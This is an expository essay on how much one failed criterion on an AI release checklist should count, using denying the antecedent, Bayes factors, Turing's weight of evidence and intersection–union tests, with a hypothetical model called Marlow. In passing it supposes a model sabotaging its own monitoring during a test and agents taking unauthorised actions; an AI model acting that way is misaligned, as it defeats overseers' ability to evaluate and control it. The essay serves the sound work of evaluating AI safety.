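Stone begins with attempts to repair the invalid form. Some philosophers read "if capital punishment deterred murder, it would be justified" as including an unstated premise that if it does not deter murder, it is not justified. This premise makes the argument valid. But if capital punishment can be justified as retribution, the added premise is false and the original inference is weak. Stone concludes that the repair gains nothing, because the same objection applies to both versions. If no such objection succeeds, he thinks the original argument is already strong, though not conclusive.

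His second argument extends Floridi's idea to cases without exact figures. Suppose Carl is guilty of a felony if he embezzled college funds, but he did not embezzle them. He could have committed another felony, but most people have not, so he is probably not guilty of one.

The third argument is about total evidence. Someone believes that Smith would make a good governor because he is honest, fiscally responsible and active in his community. If Smith turns out to be dishonest, one of the reasons for the belief is gone, and the belief should become less probable. On this view, a failed criterion leaves a gap in the developer's argument and should also make people less confident that the release is safe.

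This captures something Godden and Walton's account leaves out. Evidence that experts broke Marlow's safeguards should make people more worried about the release, and it would be odd to respond only by asking the developer for another argument. But "less probably safe" is a much weaker conclusion than "probably unsafe", and Stone's examples do not justify moving from the first to the second.

One of Stone's examples comes from the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that Darwinism undermines the idea of human dignity by casting doubt on the beliefs that people are made in God's image and are uniquely rational. Stone reads this as a successful use of denying the antecedent. But in the passage Stone quotes, Rachels adds that there are good Darwinian reasons to think no other support for human dignity is likely to be found. The conclusion is probable because of this extra claim, which is not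 part of the bare form of the argument.

### Retracting a premise and learning that it is false

Godden and Zenker (2015), in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents*, make the same objection in general terms. The argument's strength depends on how often the conclusion holds when the stated reason does not, which the premises leave out. In Carl's case, it depends on how likely he is to have committed some other felony.

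They illustrate the point with the sentence "if something is an orchid, then it is a plant". At an orchid show, something that is not an orchid may well be a chair or a visitor, so it is fairly reasonable to guess that it is not a plant. In a forest the same guess would be foolish, even though the sentence about orchids is equally true there.

One way to compare Stone's view with Godden and Walton's is to distinguish retracting a premise from conditioning on its falsity. Retracting a premise means no longer relying on it, so belief in the conclusion returns to its level before anyone offered the premise. Conditioning on the premise's falsity means accepting that it is false and working out how probable the conclusion is in that case.

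Suppose that, before anyone has seen the checklist results, informed people think there is an 80% chance that Marlow's release is safe. The developer then reports that Marlow meets all five criteria. If everyone accepts the report and believes that meeting them guarantees safety, the probability rises to 100%. Now consider two discoveries:

- The file with the results of the attack on the safeguards is corrupt, and nobody remembers the outcome. The developer withdraws its claim that Marlow meets all five criteria. If that claim was the only new evidence, the probability goes back to 80%.
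- The file is intact and shows that the experts broke the safeguards. People now know that Marlow does not meet all five criteria, and the probability can fall below 80%.

In both cases the developer has lost a reason to call the release safe, but in the second, people may also have gained a reason to call it unsafe. Godden and Walton's account describes the first case well, but Stone is right that the second can require more.

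Zenker (2014), in *Denying The Antecedent Probabilized*, adds that retraction may only delay the harder question. A developer whose system has failed a criterion might offer to stop relying on it, but the regulator can then ask how likely the release is to be safe given the failure. If both sides know about the failure, the developer cannot reasonably refuse to answer.

### How far the probability falls

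The answer depends partly on how many releases meet the list. The prior probability of safety is a weighted average of two others:

P(safe) = P(safe | met) × P(met) + P(safe | not met) × P(not met)

Here "met" means that a release meets the whole list, and the vertical bar means "given that". If P(safe) is 80% and meeting the list guarantees safety, then P(safe | met) is 100% and the formula gives these results:

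| Probability of meeting the whole list | Probability of safety, given that the release does not meet it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 79.8% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% |

In all four rows, meeting the list guarantees safety, and this release does not meet it. In the last row, every safe release meets the list, so meeting it is necessary as well as sufficient for safety, and a failure proves that the release is unsafe. In the first row, the list is so demanding that nearly all safe releases fail it too, so a failure is almost uninformative. In a similar example from Godden and Zenker, anyone who is president of the United States today was born an American citizen, but learning that someone is not the president gives almost no evidence about whether they were born one.

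The formula also supports part of Stone's position. An average cannot be lower than both of the numbers it combines. So if meeting the list makes safety more probable, and it is uncertain whether the release meets the list, then failing it must make safety less probable. Believing that a premise and its negation would both raise the probability of a conclusion is inconsistent with the ordinary rules of probability, though Zenker treats it as a failure of relevance.

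But Stone needs more than a fall in probability. "Probably unsafe" follows only if the probability of safety after the failure is below 50%. In the second row of the table, it falls from 80% to 60%, so the failure counts against the release, but the release is still more likely to be safe than not.

### The lottery ticket

Godden and Zenker's clearest example of this gap is a lottery in which a ticket wins only if its six numbers match the six drawn from 49, in any order. The following argument has the same form as the one about Marlow:

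- If the first number on a ticket does not match, the ticket does not win.
- The first number on this ticket does match.
- Therefore, this ticket wins.

Both premises can be true, and the first always is. The match is also evidence for the conclusion, because it removes one way of losing. Before the draw, a ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of winning. Once its first number has matched, its other five must match the five winning numbers among the remaining 48, so its chance rises to one in 1,712,304.

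The match has therefore multiplied the chance of winning by 49/6, or about 8.2. (Godden and Zenker call this a seven-fold improvement.) The ticket will still almost certainly lose. The evidence supports the conclusion fairly strongly, but the conclusion was initially so improbable that it remains very improbable.

A failed criterion on a checklist is like the matching number. It removes a guarantee of safety, as the match removes a guarantee of losing, and it may make danger several times more likely. If the chance that Marlow's release was unsafe was 0.1% before the failure, multiplying it by eight raises it to only 0.8%. If the chance was 10%, the same factor raises it to 80%. Someone who knows only that Marlow failed cannot tell which starting chance is right.

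### Hearing "if" as "only if"

The invalid argument is persuasive partly because people often take "if" to mean "only if". The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky named this habit conditional perfection in 1971. Their example was "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Most listeners would infer that they will not get five dollars if they don't mow the lawn, although the speaker has not said so.

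Moldovan (2009), in *Pragmatic Considerations in the Interpretation of Denying the Antecedent*, explains the habit by what listeners expect in conversation. They assume that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation needs. Someone who offers five dollars for mowing the lawn should therefore say so if washing the car would also earn the money. When the speaker mentions only mowing, listeners infer that nothing else will do. They then take mowing to be necessary as well as sufficient, and on that reading the argument from an unmown lawn to no money is valid.

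People don't infer that a condition is necessary when the speaker names several sufficient conditions. Moldovan imagines a sign on a bus that lets people use a seat if they are disabled or over 70. Nobody would conclude that a 75-year-old who isn't disabled can't use it. Some published frameworks have the same structure. They allow a release if a model has low capability or sufficient safeguards, so a careful reader should not treat either condition as necessary. A checklist that gives only one way to get approval is easier to misread as a list of necessary conditions.

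A promise also differs from a claim about safety. The person offering five dollars decides what will earn the money, so listeners have good reason to think that mowing is the only way to get it. A developer also decides what will earn its approval, but it does not decide what makes a system safe.

Godden and Zenker cite a psychology study published in 2000 by Mike Oaksford, Nick Chater and Joanne Larkin, in which participants evaluated arguments, including some that denied the antecedent. Their evaluations closely matched the answers that were rational according to a Bayesian model. This suggests that people do not treat all arguments of this form alike, and may take account of probabilities that nobody has stated.

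Godden and Zenker are not convinced that people do this reliably. In other experiments, people's answers to reasoning problems changed with the order of the premises and with whether a clause contained a negation, neither of which affects the logic. They also suggest that people may do well with promises and threats because they follow conversational cues, without tracking how often exceptions occur. Even if people have a good sense of the probabilities in everyday life, it may not help them much with AI releases. Most people have seen enough houses with the lights off to have some idea how often nobody is home, but few have seen enough releases fail a documentation check to know how many were safe.

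### The size and direction of the effect

The dispute gives little support to a general rule that one failed criterion makes a release unsafe, or even probably unsafe. Godden and Zenker are right that the size of the effect depends on facts outside the argument. On a real checklist, those facts can also determine whether the failure counts for or against safety.

If meeting the whole list guarantees safety, then learning only that a release has not met it cannot make safety more probable. Few lists offer such a guarantee, though. Suppose that 95% of the releases that meet a list are safe, so a release that meets it is probably safe. If 97% of the releases that do not meet it are also safe, failing the list is slight evidence of safety. A developer could have such a list without noticing, because nearly every release that met it would be safe.

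Even when the whole list does guarantee safety, failing one particular criterion can make safety more probable. Imagine 100 releases, of which 60 are safe:

- 20 meet all five criteria, and all 20 are safe.
- 40 have complete documentation but fail something else, and 10 of these are safe.
- 40 have incomplete documentation, and 30 of these are safe, because developers in this example mostly neglect the paperwork for small, weak models.

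Someone who knows nothing else about a release should think it has a 60% chance of being safe. If they learn that its documentation is incomplete, they should raise this to 75%, because half of safe releases fail the documentation criterion, compared with only a quarter of unsafe ones. The release has lost the guarantee that it is safe if it meets every criterion, but the likelihood ratio, which compares the two failure rates, can't be calculated from that guarantee.

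## Measuring the weight of one failure

The likelihood ratio of a failure is the probability that an unsafe release fails the criterion, divided by the false alarm rate. Suppose Marlow's documentation is incomplete, and 30% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones fail this criterion. The likelihood ratio is then 3. Suppose also that the release had a 10% chance of being unsafe before anyone checked the documentation. This is the chance that its risk exceeds the level the developer accepts, and it may be far higher than the chance of a catastrophe.

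Bayes' rule gives the probabilities after the failure:

P(unsafe | fail) = P(fail | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(fail)

P(safe | fail) = P(fail | safe) × P(safe) / P(fail)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(fail) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(unsafe | fail) / P(safe | fail) = [P(unsafe) / P(safe)] × [P(fail | unsafe) / P(fail | safe)]

The left side is the odds, after the failure, that the release is unsafe. The right side is the odds before the failure multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Marlow's odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

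Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 releases like Marlow, 100 are unsafe and 30 of these fail, while 900 are safe and 90 of these fail. So 30 of the 120 releases that fail are unsafe, or 25%. Among the 880 that pass, 70 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the chance that a release is unsafe from 10% to about 8%.

### The weight of evidence

Alan Turing used the likelihood ratio in codebreaking during the Second World War. According to I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, Turing called it the "factor in favour" of a hypothesis, and statisticians now usually call it the Bayes factor. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing, defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of this factor. Turing's unit for it was the ban, named after the town of Banbury, where a printer made the sheets the codebreakers wrote on. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, so

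weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio).

Marlow's incomplete documentation has a weight of 4.8 decibans in favour of "unsafe". If the documentation had been complete, the likelihood ratio would have been 70%/90%, or 7/9, and the weight would have been 1.1 decibans in favour of "safe". Good considered one deciban about the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive, so the developer would hardly notice the effect of a pass.

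Good argues that the weight of a piece of evidence in a trial can depend only on how probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty and how probable it is if they are innocent. How suspicious the accused seemed beforehand affects the verdict but not the weight. Likewise, a failed criterion with a likelihood ratio of 3 is equally strong evidence whether it raises the chance that a release is unsafe from 0.1% to 0.3%, from 10% to 25%, or from 50% to 75%.

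The likelihood ratio is a better measure of a failure than the number of percentage points the failure adds. Good points out that rises from 50% to 75% and from 75% to 100% are the same size in points, although the second ends in certainty, which no finite weight of evidence could produce.

The ratio also measures the strength of an argument, which its logical form does not show. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) uses it this way because a reason offered against a claim is not necessarily a good one. The paper's example is a person who denies that a book is in the library because the moon is made of cheese. The objection that a system failed a criterion can be almost as weak a reason against release, or close to decisive, depending on the two failure rates.

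### Why a pass and a failure have opposite effects

Failing a criterion lowers the probability of safety exactly when passing it raises that probability. The proof needs only the assumption that both results are possible. It starts from the same weighted average as before, now for a single criterion:

P(safe) = P(safe | pass) × P(pass) + P(safe | fail) × P(fail).

Since P(pass) and P(fail) add up to 1, it is also true that

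P(safe) = P(safe) × P(pass) + P(safe) × P(fail).

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

P(pass) × [P(safe | pass) − P(safe)] = P(fail) × [P(safe) − P(safe | fail)].

The left bracket is how much a pass raises the probability of safety, and the right bracket is how much a failure lowers it. P(pass) and P(fail) are both positive, so if one bracket is positive, the other must be too.

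*On the symmetry of evidential support* (Molnar, 2026) gives seven proofs that B is evidence for A if and only if A is evidence for B. For a checklist, passing a criterion therefore makes safety more probable exactly when safe releases pass it more often than unsafe ones do. Someone who knows only that safe releases pass more often can tell that a failure makes safety less probable, but not by how much.

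A failure and a pass can change the probability of safety by very different amounts. Eells and Fitelson, in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, show that several symmetries one might expect in degrees of support do not hold in general. In the equation above, the rarer result has the larger effect. Marlow had a 12% chance of failing on documentation, and the failure lowers the probability of safety by 15 points. A pass would have raised it by only 2.

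Two other criteria show how lopsided this can become. One is a rule-out test that every unsafe release fails, along with 60% of safe ones. (For simplicity, assume that the danger it tests for is the only one.) The other is an alarm that hardly ever goes off, such as one triggered when a model sabotages its own monitoring during a test. It goes off for 1% of unsafe releases and 0.01% of safe ones. In both cases, assume the release has a 10% chance of being unsafe before the result is known.

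| Criterion | Unsafe releases that fail | Safe releases that fail | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Chance unsafe after a failure | Chance unsafe after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% | 8% |
| Rule-out test | 100% | 60% | 1.7 | 16% | 0% |
| Rare alarm | 1% | 0.01% | 100 | 92% | 9.9% |

Passing the rule-out test shows that the system does not have the problem, but failing it is only weak evidence that it does. With the rare alarm, a failure shows that the problem exists, and a pass is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A developer who gave every criterion one point for a pass and zero for a failure would therefore misjudge the results of both tests.

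### A necessary condition with an imperfect test

Marlow's agent tests check for a necessary condition, that it will not take serious unauthorised actions in use, but they can err. Suppose that half of unsafe releases lack this condition and the other half are unsafe for different reasons. The test catches 80% of the releases that lack it. Its false alarm rate is 5%, and it also wrongly fails 5% of the unsafe releases that do have the condition. If 10% of 10,000 releases are unsafe, the results are as follows:

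| Group | Releases | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, lacks the condition | 500 | 400 |
| Unsafe for another reason | 500 | 25 |
| Safe | 9,000 | 450 |

Of the 875 releases that fail, 425 are unsafe, so a failure raises the chance that Marlow's release is unsafe from 10% to about 49%. More than half of the failures are false alarms because 90% of all releases are safe.

The likelihood ratio gives the same result. A failure is 16 times as probable for a release that lacks the condition as for a safe one (80% against 5%). It is equally probable for a safe release and one that is unsafe for another reason, so that ratio is 1. *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, by Good, states that when a hypothesis covers several alternatives, its factor is the weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the average of 16 and 1 is 8.5, so a failure changes the odds that a release is unsafe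 from 1:9 to 8.5:9.

A better test would make a failure stronger evidence, and reducing false alarms would help much more than improving detection. If the test caught every release that lacks the condition, a failure would raise the chance that a release lacks it to 54%. If the test still caught only 80% of them but its false alarm rate fell to 1%, a failure would raise that chance to 82%. Only a test with no false alarms would raise it to 100%.

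The weight of the failure also depends on how many unsafe releases lack this condition. If only a tenth of them do, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.5, and the chance that the release is unsafe after a failure is 22%. That is less than the 25% after the documentation failure, even though this criterion tests for something safety requires and the other concerns paperwork. A failed test of a necessary condition therefore doesn't always count more against release than other failures.

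### When a failure favours safety

Failing one criterion can make it more probable that a system is safe, even when meeting every criterion on the list would guarantee safety. Incomplete documentation was one example, and a missing safeguard can be another.

Suppose that developers put a safeguard on 40% of models because they consider those models dangerous. The safeguard works in half of these models, which makes them safe, and the other half are unsafe. The remaining 60% of models have no safeguard, and 90% of those are harmless. Out of 100 models:

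| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a safeguard | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Has no safeguard | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| All models | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Suppose a regulator now writes a checklist with two criteria: the model has a safeguard, and experts have not broken any safeguard it has. If the experts always break safeguards that don't work, every model that meets both criteria is safe. Yet learning that a model fails the first criterion because it has no safeguard raises the probability that it is safe from 74% to 90%. The likelihood ratio of this failure is about 0.3, because 23% of unsafe models and 73% of safe models have no safeguard.

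If the regulator learns only that a model has failed at least one of the two criteria, the probability that it is safe falls to 67.5%, since 54 of the 80 models that fail are safe. The failure counts against safety until the regulator finds out which criterion the model failed. If the model failed the second, it is certainly unsafe.

A missing safeguard is evidence of safety here only because developers leave safeguards off models they believe to be harmless, so this is not a reason to remove safeguards. Removing them from the 40 dangerous models would make the 20 safe ones among them unsafe, and the proportion of safe models would fall from 74% to 54%.

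### Carnap's chess tournament

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed that two pieces of evidence can each make a hypothesis more likely but together make it less likely. His example, which Salmon retells in *Confirmation and Relevance*, is a chess tournament in which ten players have equal chances of winning. In one version, learning that the winner is a local player raises the chance that a man has won from 50% to 60%, and so does learning that the winner is a junior. But learning that the winner is both lowers it to 33%, because two of the three local juniors are women.

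Salmon also gives a version with different players, which is closer to the safeguard example:

| | Local | From out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1 woman | 2 men |
| Senior | 2 men | 1 man, 4 women |

The chance that a woman wins is 50%. If the winner is both local and a junior, a woman has certainly won. But only one of the three local players is a woman, so learning just that the winner is local lowers the chance to 33%. Learning that the winner is not local raises it to 57%. Learning whether the winner is a junior has the same effects. If "a woman wins" stands for a safe release and the two facts stand for criteria, then meeting both criteria guarantees safety, but failing either one makes safety more probable.

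Salmon used this tournament to show that evidence can refute two hypotheses taken together while supporting each one separately. Learning that a man won rules out a winner who is both local and junior, but it raises the chance that the winner is local from 30% to 40%, and likewise the chance that the winner is a junior. By Molnar's symmetry, if a man's victory is evidence that the winner is local, then a local winner is evidence that a man won.

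Salmon traces such results to evidence that changes how two facts are related. Among all ten players, being local and being a junior are almost independent, since 10% of the players are both, compared with the 9% expected under independence. Among the women, the only local player is also the only junior, so each fact implies the other. If the two facts had been independent both among all the players and among the women, and each had counted against a woman's victory, then together they would also have counted against it.

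A checklist can behave like this tournament when safe releases usually meet both of two criteria or neither, and unsafe releases usually meet just one. Suppose the criteria are a filter for dangerous requests and a team that monitors users. Weak, harmless models may have neither, and carefully managed powerful models may have both. If the unsafe releases are mostly powerful models with only one, then a filter is a bad sign until an evaluator learns that there is also a monitoring team.

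It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Salmon knew of no case in the history of science, and thought that scientists usually know enough about their evidence and hypotheses to rule it out. Koscholke (2024), in *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation*, generated 10 million random probability distributions to estimate how often a related effect, Simpson's paradox, occurs. In this paradox, evidence supports a hypothesis within each of two groups but not in the two groups combined. It occurred in about 3% of the cases where the evidence supported the hypothesis within both groups.

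That figure may be a poor guide to AI releases, because developers add safeguards in response to danger, which makes a safeguard a sign of danger. A developer should therefore expect reversals more often for criteria about safeguards than for criteria about, say, test scores.

### Making the criterion conditional on capability

The regulator can fix the checklist by replacing its two criteria with a single conditional one: if the model has a dangerous capability, it has a safeguard that works. A harmless model without a safeguard now passes. This is logically equivalent to "the model lacks the capability or has a working safeguard", the form that OpenAI's framework and several others already use.

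Suppose the six unsafe models without safeguards have the dangerous capability but their developers missed it. If the regulator can identify every dangerous model, the 26 models that fail the new criterion are all unsafe and the 74 that pass are all safe. If the regulator relies on the developers' judgement of capability, the six pass, so 20 models fail, all of them unsafe, and 74 of the 80 that pass (92.5%) are safe. In both cases a failure now counts against safety, as most people would expect.

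The new criterion works because it compares models that are equally dangerous. Among the 46 models that really have the capability, half of those with a safeguard are safe, and none of those without one are. But the regulator now depends more on the capability tests, because a model that wrongly tests as harmless passes without anyone examining its safeguards.

A regulator that cannot change the checklist can make the same correction when interpreting a failure, by using failure rates for models of similar capability. A missing safeguard counts as the same failure on the checklist for a small translation model and for a model that can find unknown security flaws, but the likelihood ratios are very different.

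### Where the failure rates could come from

All the failure rates so far are invented, and real ones are difficult to obtain. Counting how many safe and unsafe past releases failed each criterion requires knowing which releases were safe. Few AI releases have known outcomes, and an uneventful release may still have been unsafe. If a developer accepts a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a release with twice that risk is unsafe but will still end without a catastrophe 998 times in 1,000.

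A conjunctive rule makes the weight of one failure harder to measure. It blocks every system that fails even one criterion, so nobody finds out how many of those systems would have been safe to release. If the developer fixes a system and then releases it, the outcome is evidence only about the repaired version. The remaining records are mostly of systems that passed, which can't show how much a failure matters.

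Developers could estimate how often a test errs by training some models to have a dangerous capability and counting how many the test catches. They could also test models that clearly lack the capability and count the false alarms. These experiments could provide figures like the 80% and 5% in the agent test example, but not the share of unsafe releases that lack the condition, which the example also needed.

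Small experiments also leave a lot of uncertainty about how much a failure should count. Suppose that a developer runs the agent tests on 20 models known to be safe, and none of them fail. Even if the false alarm rate were 14%, this would happen about 5% of the time. At that rate, a failure would raise the chance that Marlow's release is unsafe to only 27%, compared with nearly 100% if the rate were near zero.

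Jailbreaks, leaks and harmful actions by agents are more common than catastrophes, so developers could also check whether releases that failed a criterion later had more of them. This helps only if small incidents have similar causes to large ones, which is plausible for unauthorised actions by agents but less so for biological weapons.

Much of the estimate will have to come from expert judgement. Good thinks that in legal cases the ratio of the two probabilities must be easier to judge directly than each probability separately, because both are usually tiny. Likewise, an expert on AI releases may have no idea what percentage of unsafe releases have incomplete documentation, but may be fairly confident that it is two to four times the percentage for safe ones.

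A theorem of Turing's offers a check on such judgements. For safe releases, the average likelihood ratio over all possible results must be 1. In the documentation example, 10% of safe releases fail, with a ratio of 3, and 90% pass, with a ratio of 7/9. The average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. If an expert says that a failure triples the odds, that 10% of safe releases fail and that a pass leaves the odds unchanged, the average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so at least one of the three judgements is wrong.

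The starting probability is also uncertain, and it depends on the comparison group. Good notes that an accused person's initial probability of guilt is much lower if a court treats them as a random person in the world than if it knows they live in the village where the crime took place. For Marlow, the group could be all AI releases or only releases of equally capable models that work as agents. The narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer cases. With either group, the developer must not count Marlow's capability in both the starting probability and the likelihood ratio.

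### Reporting a range

Good regards probabilities with upper and lower limits as more fundamental than exact ones, though he uses exact ones for simplicity. For a failed criterion, limits are also more honest, since a report that the chance has risen to "25%" suggests a precision that the developer does not have. The developer can choose low, central and high values for the starting probability and the likelihood ratio, and apply the odds form to each pair:

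| Estimate | Chance unsafe before | Likelihood ratio | Chance unsafe after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 2 | 10% |
| Central | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| High | 20% | 6 | 60% |

The range from 10% to 60% is wide because the low estimate combines two optimistic assumptions and the high estimate combines two pessimistic ones. The developer should also explain where each value came from, since a limit based on 200 test models deserves more trust than one expert's guess.

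A report should give the likelihood ratio separately from the final probability. A regulator that thinks Marlow's release had a 30% chance of being unsafe before the failure can then use the range of 2 to 6 to update its own estimate, which gives 46% to 72%. The two sides may find that they agree on how much the failure counts and disagree only about how safe Marlow looked beforehand.

Sometimes the range for the likelihood ratio will include 1. If a developer thinks the ratio for a missing safeguard could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4, a starting chance of 10% could fall to 5% or rise to 31%. The developer should then report that it does not know whether the failure counts for or against safety, and find out how capable the model is before giving the failure any weight.

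## One failure among many criteria

Suppose a regulator replaces Marlow's five criteria with a list of 20. Unsafe releases fail each criterion 15% of the time and safe ones 5% of the time, so a single failure has a likelihood ratio of 3, as the incomplete documentation did. The release again has a 10% chance of being unsafe before testing. Assume too that the criteria are independent, meaning that failing one doesn't change the chance of failing another among safe releases or among unsafe ones.

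A safe release has a 95% chance of passing each criterion, so its chance of passing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A conjunctive rule, which requires a pass on every criterion, would block the other 64% of safe releases. It would also block nearly every unsafe release, since an unsafe release has an 85% chance of passing each criterion and only a 3.9% chance (0.85²⁰) of passing all 20.

### Different reports of a failure

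Of 10,000 releases like this, 9,000 are safe and 1,000 are unsafe. Their results would be roughly as follows:

| Result | Safe releases | Unsafe releases | Chance that such a release is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 passed | 3,226 | 39 | 1.2% |
| Exactly one failed | 3,396 | 137 | 3.9% |
| Exactly two failed | 1,698 | 229 | 12% |
| Three or more failed | 679 | 595 | 47% |
| At least one failed | 5,774 | 961 | 14% |

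(Because of rounding, the last row is not exactly the sum of the three above it.)

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same percentages. If a release fails exactly k criteria, the odds that it is unsafe are

1/9 × 3ᵏ × (0.85/0.95)²⁰⁻ᵏ.

Each failure multiplies the odds by 3, and each pass multiplies them by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. With one failure and 19 passes, the odds are 1/9 × 3 × 0.121, or 0.040, which is a probability of 3.9%.

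"At least one failed" is a more worrying report than "exactly one failed" because it also covers releases with many failures. The 14% figure for "at least one failed" is an average over releases with one, two, and three or more failures.

A news story that Marlow "failed a safety criterion" could therefore mean several things. Readers should put the chance that the release is unsafe at 3.9% if they know that Marlow passed the other 19 criteria, 14% if they know only that it failed at least one, and 25% if they know that it failed one particular criterion but know nothing about the rest.

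### Danger compared with what?

A release can fail a criterion and still look safer than it did before testing, because its passes can lower the chance that it is unsafe by more than the failure raises it. Here, the chance was 10% before testing and 1.3% after 19 passes. The last result was a failure with a likelihood ratio of 3, which tripled the odds and raised the chance to 3.9%. A pass would have lowered it to 1.2%.

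A student who gets 19 out of 20 questions right is in a similar position. The wrong answer is evidence that the student knows less than someone with full marks, but the whole result is better than most teachers would have expected.

Whether one failed criterion is evidence of danger depends on the comparison. A release that fails one criterion and passes the rest is about three times as likely to be unsafe as one that passes them all, but less than half as likely to be unsafe as one that hasn't been tested. A developer who cites only the second comparison and a critic who cites only the first can both have their figures right.

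In this example, about ten passes cancel one failure. On a list of five such criteria, one failure and four passes would raise the chance that the release is unsafe from 10% to 18%. On a list of 11, one failure and ten passes would leave that chance almost unchanged.

This could tempt a developer to add easy criteria so that a failure looks small. But if ten of the 19 passes were on criteria unrelated to safety, the chance after the failure would be 11%, not 3.9%. A report that Marlow "met 95% of its criteria" does not show which case applies.

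### Longer lists

The more criteria a list has, the less it means to fail the list as a whole. The following table uses the same failure rates as before:

| Criteria on the list | Safe releases that fail at least one | Unsafe releases that fail at least one | Likelihood ratio of "at least one failed" | Chance unsafe if at least one failed | Chance unsafe if all passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 3.0 | 25% | 9% |
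| 5 | 23% | 56% | 2.5 | 21% | 6% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 2.0 | 18% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 96% | 1.5 | 14% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 92% | 99.97% | 1.1 | 11% | 0.04% |

With 50 criteria, almost every release fails at least one, so a single failure is almost no evidence that a system is unsafe, while passing all 50 is very strong evidence that it is safe. A long list of criteria that must all be passed therefore works like a rule-out test, even if no single criterion on it does.

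### Criteria of different weight

Few real lists have 20 equally informative criteria. Suppose 19 of the criteria stay the same, but the other one is a much better test. Half of unsafe releases and 1% of safe ones fail it, so failing it has a likelihood ratio of 50.

If Marlow fails only the strong criterion, the chance that its release is unsafe is 40%. If it fails only one of the weaker criteria, the chance is 2.2%, because it has passed the strong one. Marlow scores 19 out of 20 in both cases. A regulator who knew only this score would have to use the average for all releases with a single failure, which is 2.8%. This is close to the lower figure because most of those releases failed a weaker criterion.

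It would take about four failures on the weaker criteria to cause as much concern as the strong one does alone. Three of them, with everything else passed, give 20%, and four give 46%. A rule that allows a fixed number of failures would treat Marlow's failure on the strong criterion as less serious than two failures on the weaker ones, when it is far more serious. (Two weaker failures with everything else passed give only 7%.)

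A better report would name the failed criteria and give a likelihood ratio for each result. The regulator could then multiply all 20 ratios, as long as the criteria are close to independent.

### Intersection–union tests

Statisticians use the term "intersection–union test" for a rule that requires every test to pass. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considers a buyer who will accept a product only if it meets several standards. His example is upholstery fabric, which must meet nine standards, including strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer wants to limit the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting fabric that misses at least one standard. The manufacturer worries about the producer's risk, the chance that the buyer rejects good fabric.

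Berger's proposal is to test each standard separately and accept the fabric only if it passes every test. Each test must have at most some small chance, called α (alpha), of passing fabric that misses its standard. He proves that the chance of wrongly accepting a roll of fabric is then also at most α, however many standards there are. The proof is short. Suppose the fabric misses the standard for fire resistance. To get through, it must pass all nine tests, so in particular it must pass the fire test. Therefore

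P(pass every test) ≤ P(pass the fire test) ≤ α.

The same argument works for any other standard the fabric might miss. It does not need the tests to be independent.

Running many tests requires a statistical correction when one success is enough. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, covers drug trials that measure several outcomes. If a useless drug had a 2.5% chance of seeming to work on each of ten independent outcomes, it would seem to work on at least one about 22% of the time, and a company that needed only one success could claim it. If the drug has to succeed on every outcome, the additional outcomes give it no extra chance to pass by luck, and the FDA asks for no correction.

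Requiring a product to pass every criterion makes more good products fail. In the FDA's example, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug's real effect on each of two independent outcomes, but only a 64% chance of detecting both. The FDA therefore recommends larger trials, with about a 90% chance of success on each outcome. It also advises against requiring more than two outcomes without a strong clinical reason, and a checklist of 20 criteria requires far more.

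### Software releases at Spotify

Spotify uses this kind of rule to decide whether to release changes to its product. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the company tries a change on some users and compares them with others. If a change is meant to increase music listening, podcast minutes might be a "guardrail" metric, and the change would then pass only if the data showed that any fall in podcast minutes was smaller than a set margin.

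Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the guardrail tests need no correction for the number of tests to limit wrong releases, because a change must pass all of them. But the experiment has to be larger, or too many harmless changes will fail. With 20 independent guardrails and an 80% chance of passing each, a harmless change would pass them all only about 1% of the time. It would need about a 99% chance of passing each to have an 80% chance of passing all 20.

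Spotify also runs a second test on every guardrail metric, which looks for evidence that the metric has got worse. A change that fails the guardrail test may have reduced podcast listening, or the experiment may have had too few users to tell. A change that triggers the second test has probably done harm. Running both tests distinguishes a lack of evidence that a change is safe from evidence that it is harmful. AI developers could do the same when testing agents, by reporting "we cannot rule out serious unauthorised actions at the required rate" separately from "we saw Marlow take one".

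### Looser tests or better ones

Making each test easier to pass would reduce the number of good products rejected. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) argue in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"* that the FDA's rule can be much stricter than intended. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent outcomes, its chance of passing both tests at the 2.5% level is 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600. The FDA could let such a drug pass each test 15.8% of the time and still approve it only 2.5% of the time. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) also allows researchers to relax the individual tests to make up for the low chance of passing them all.

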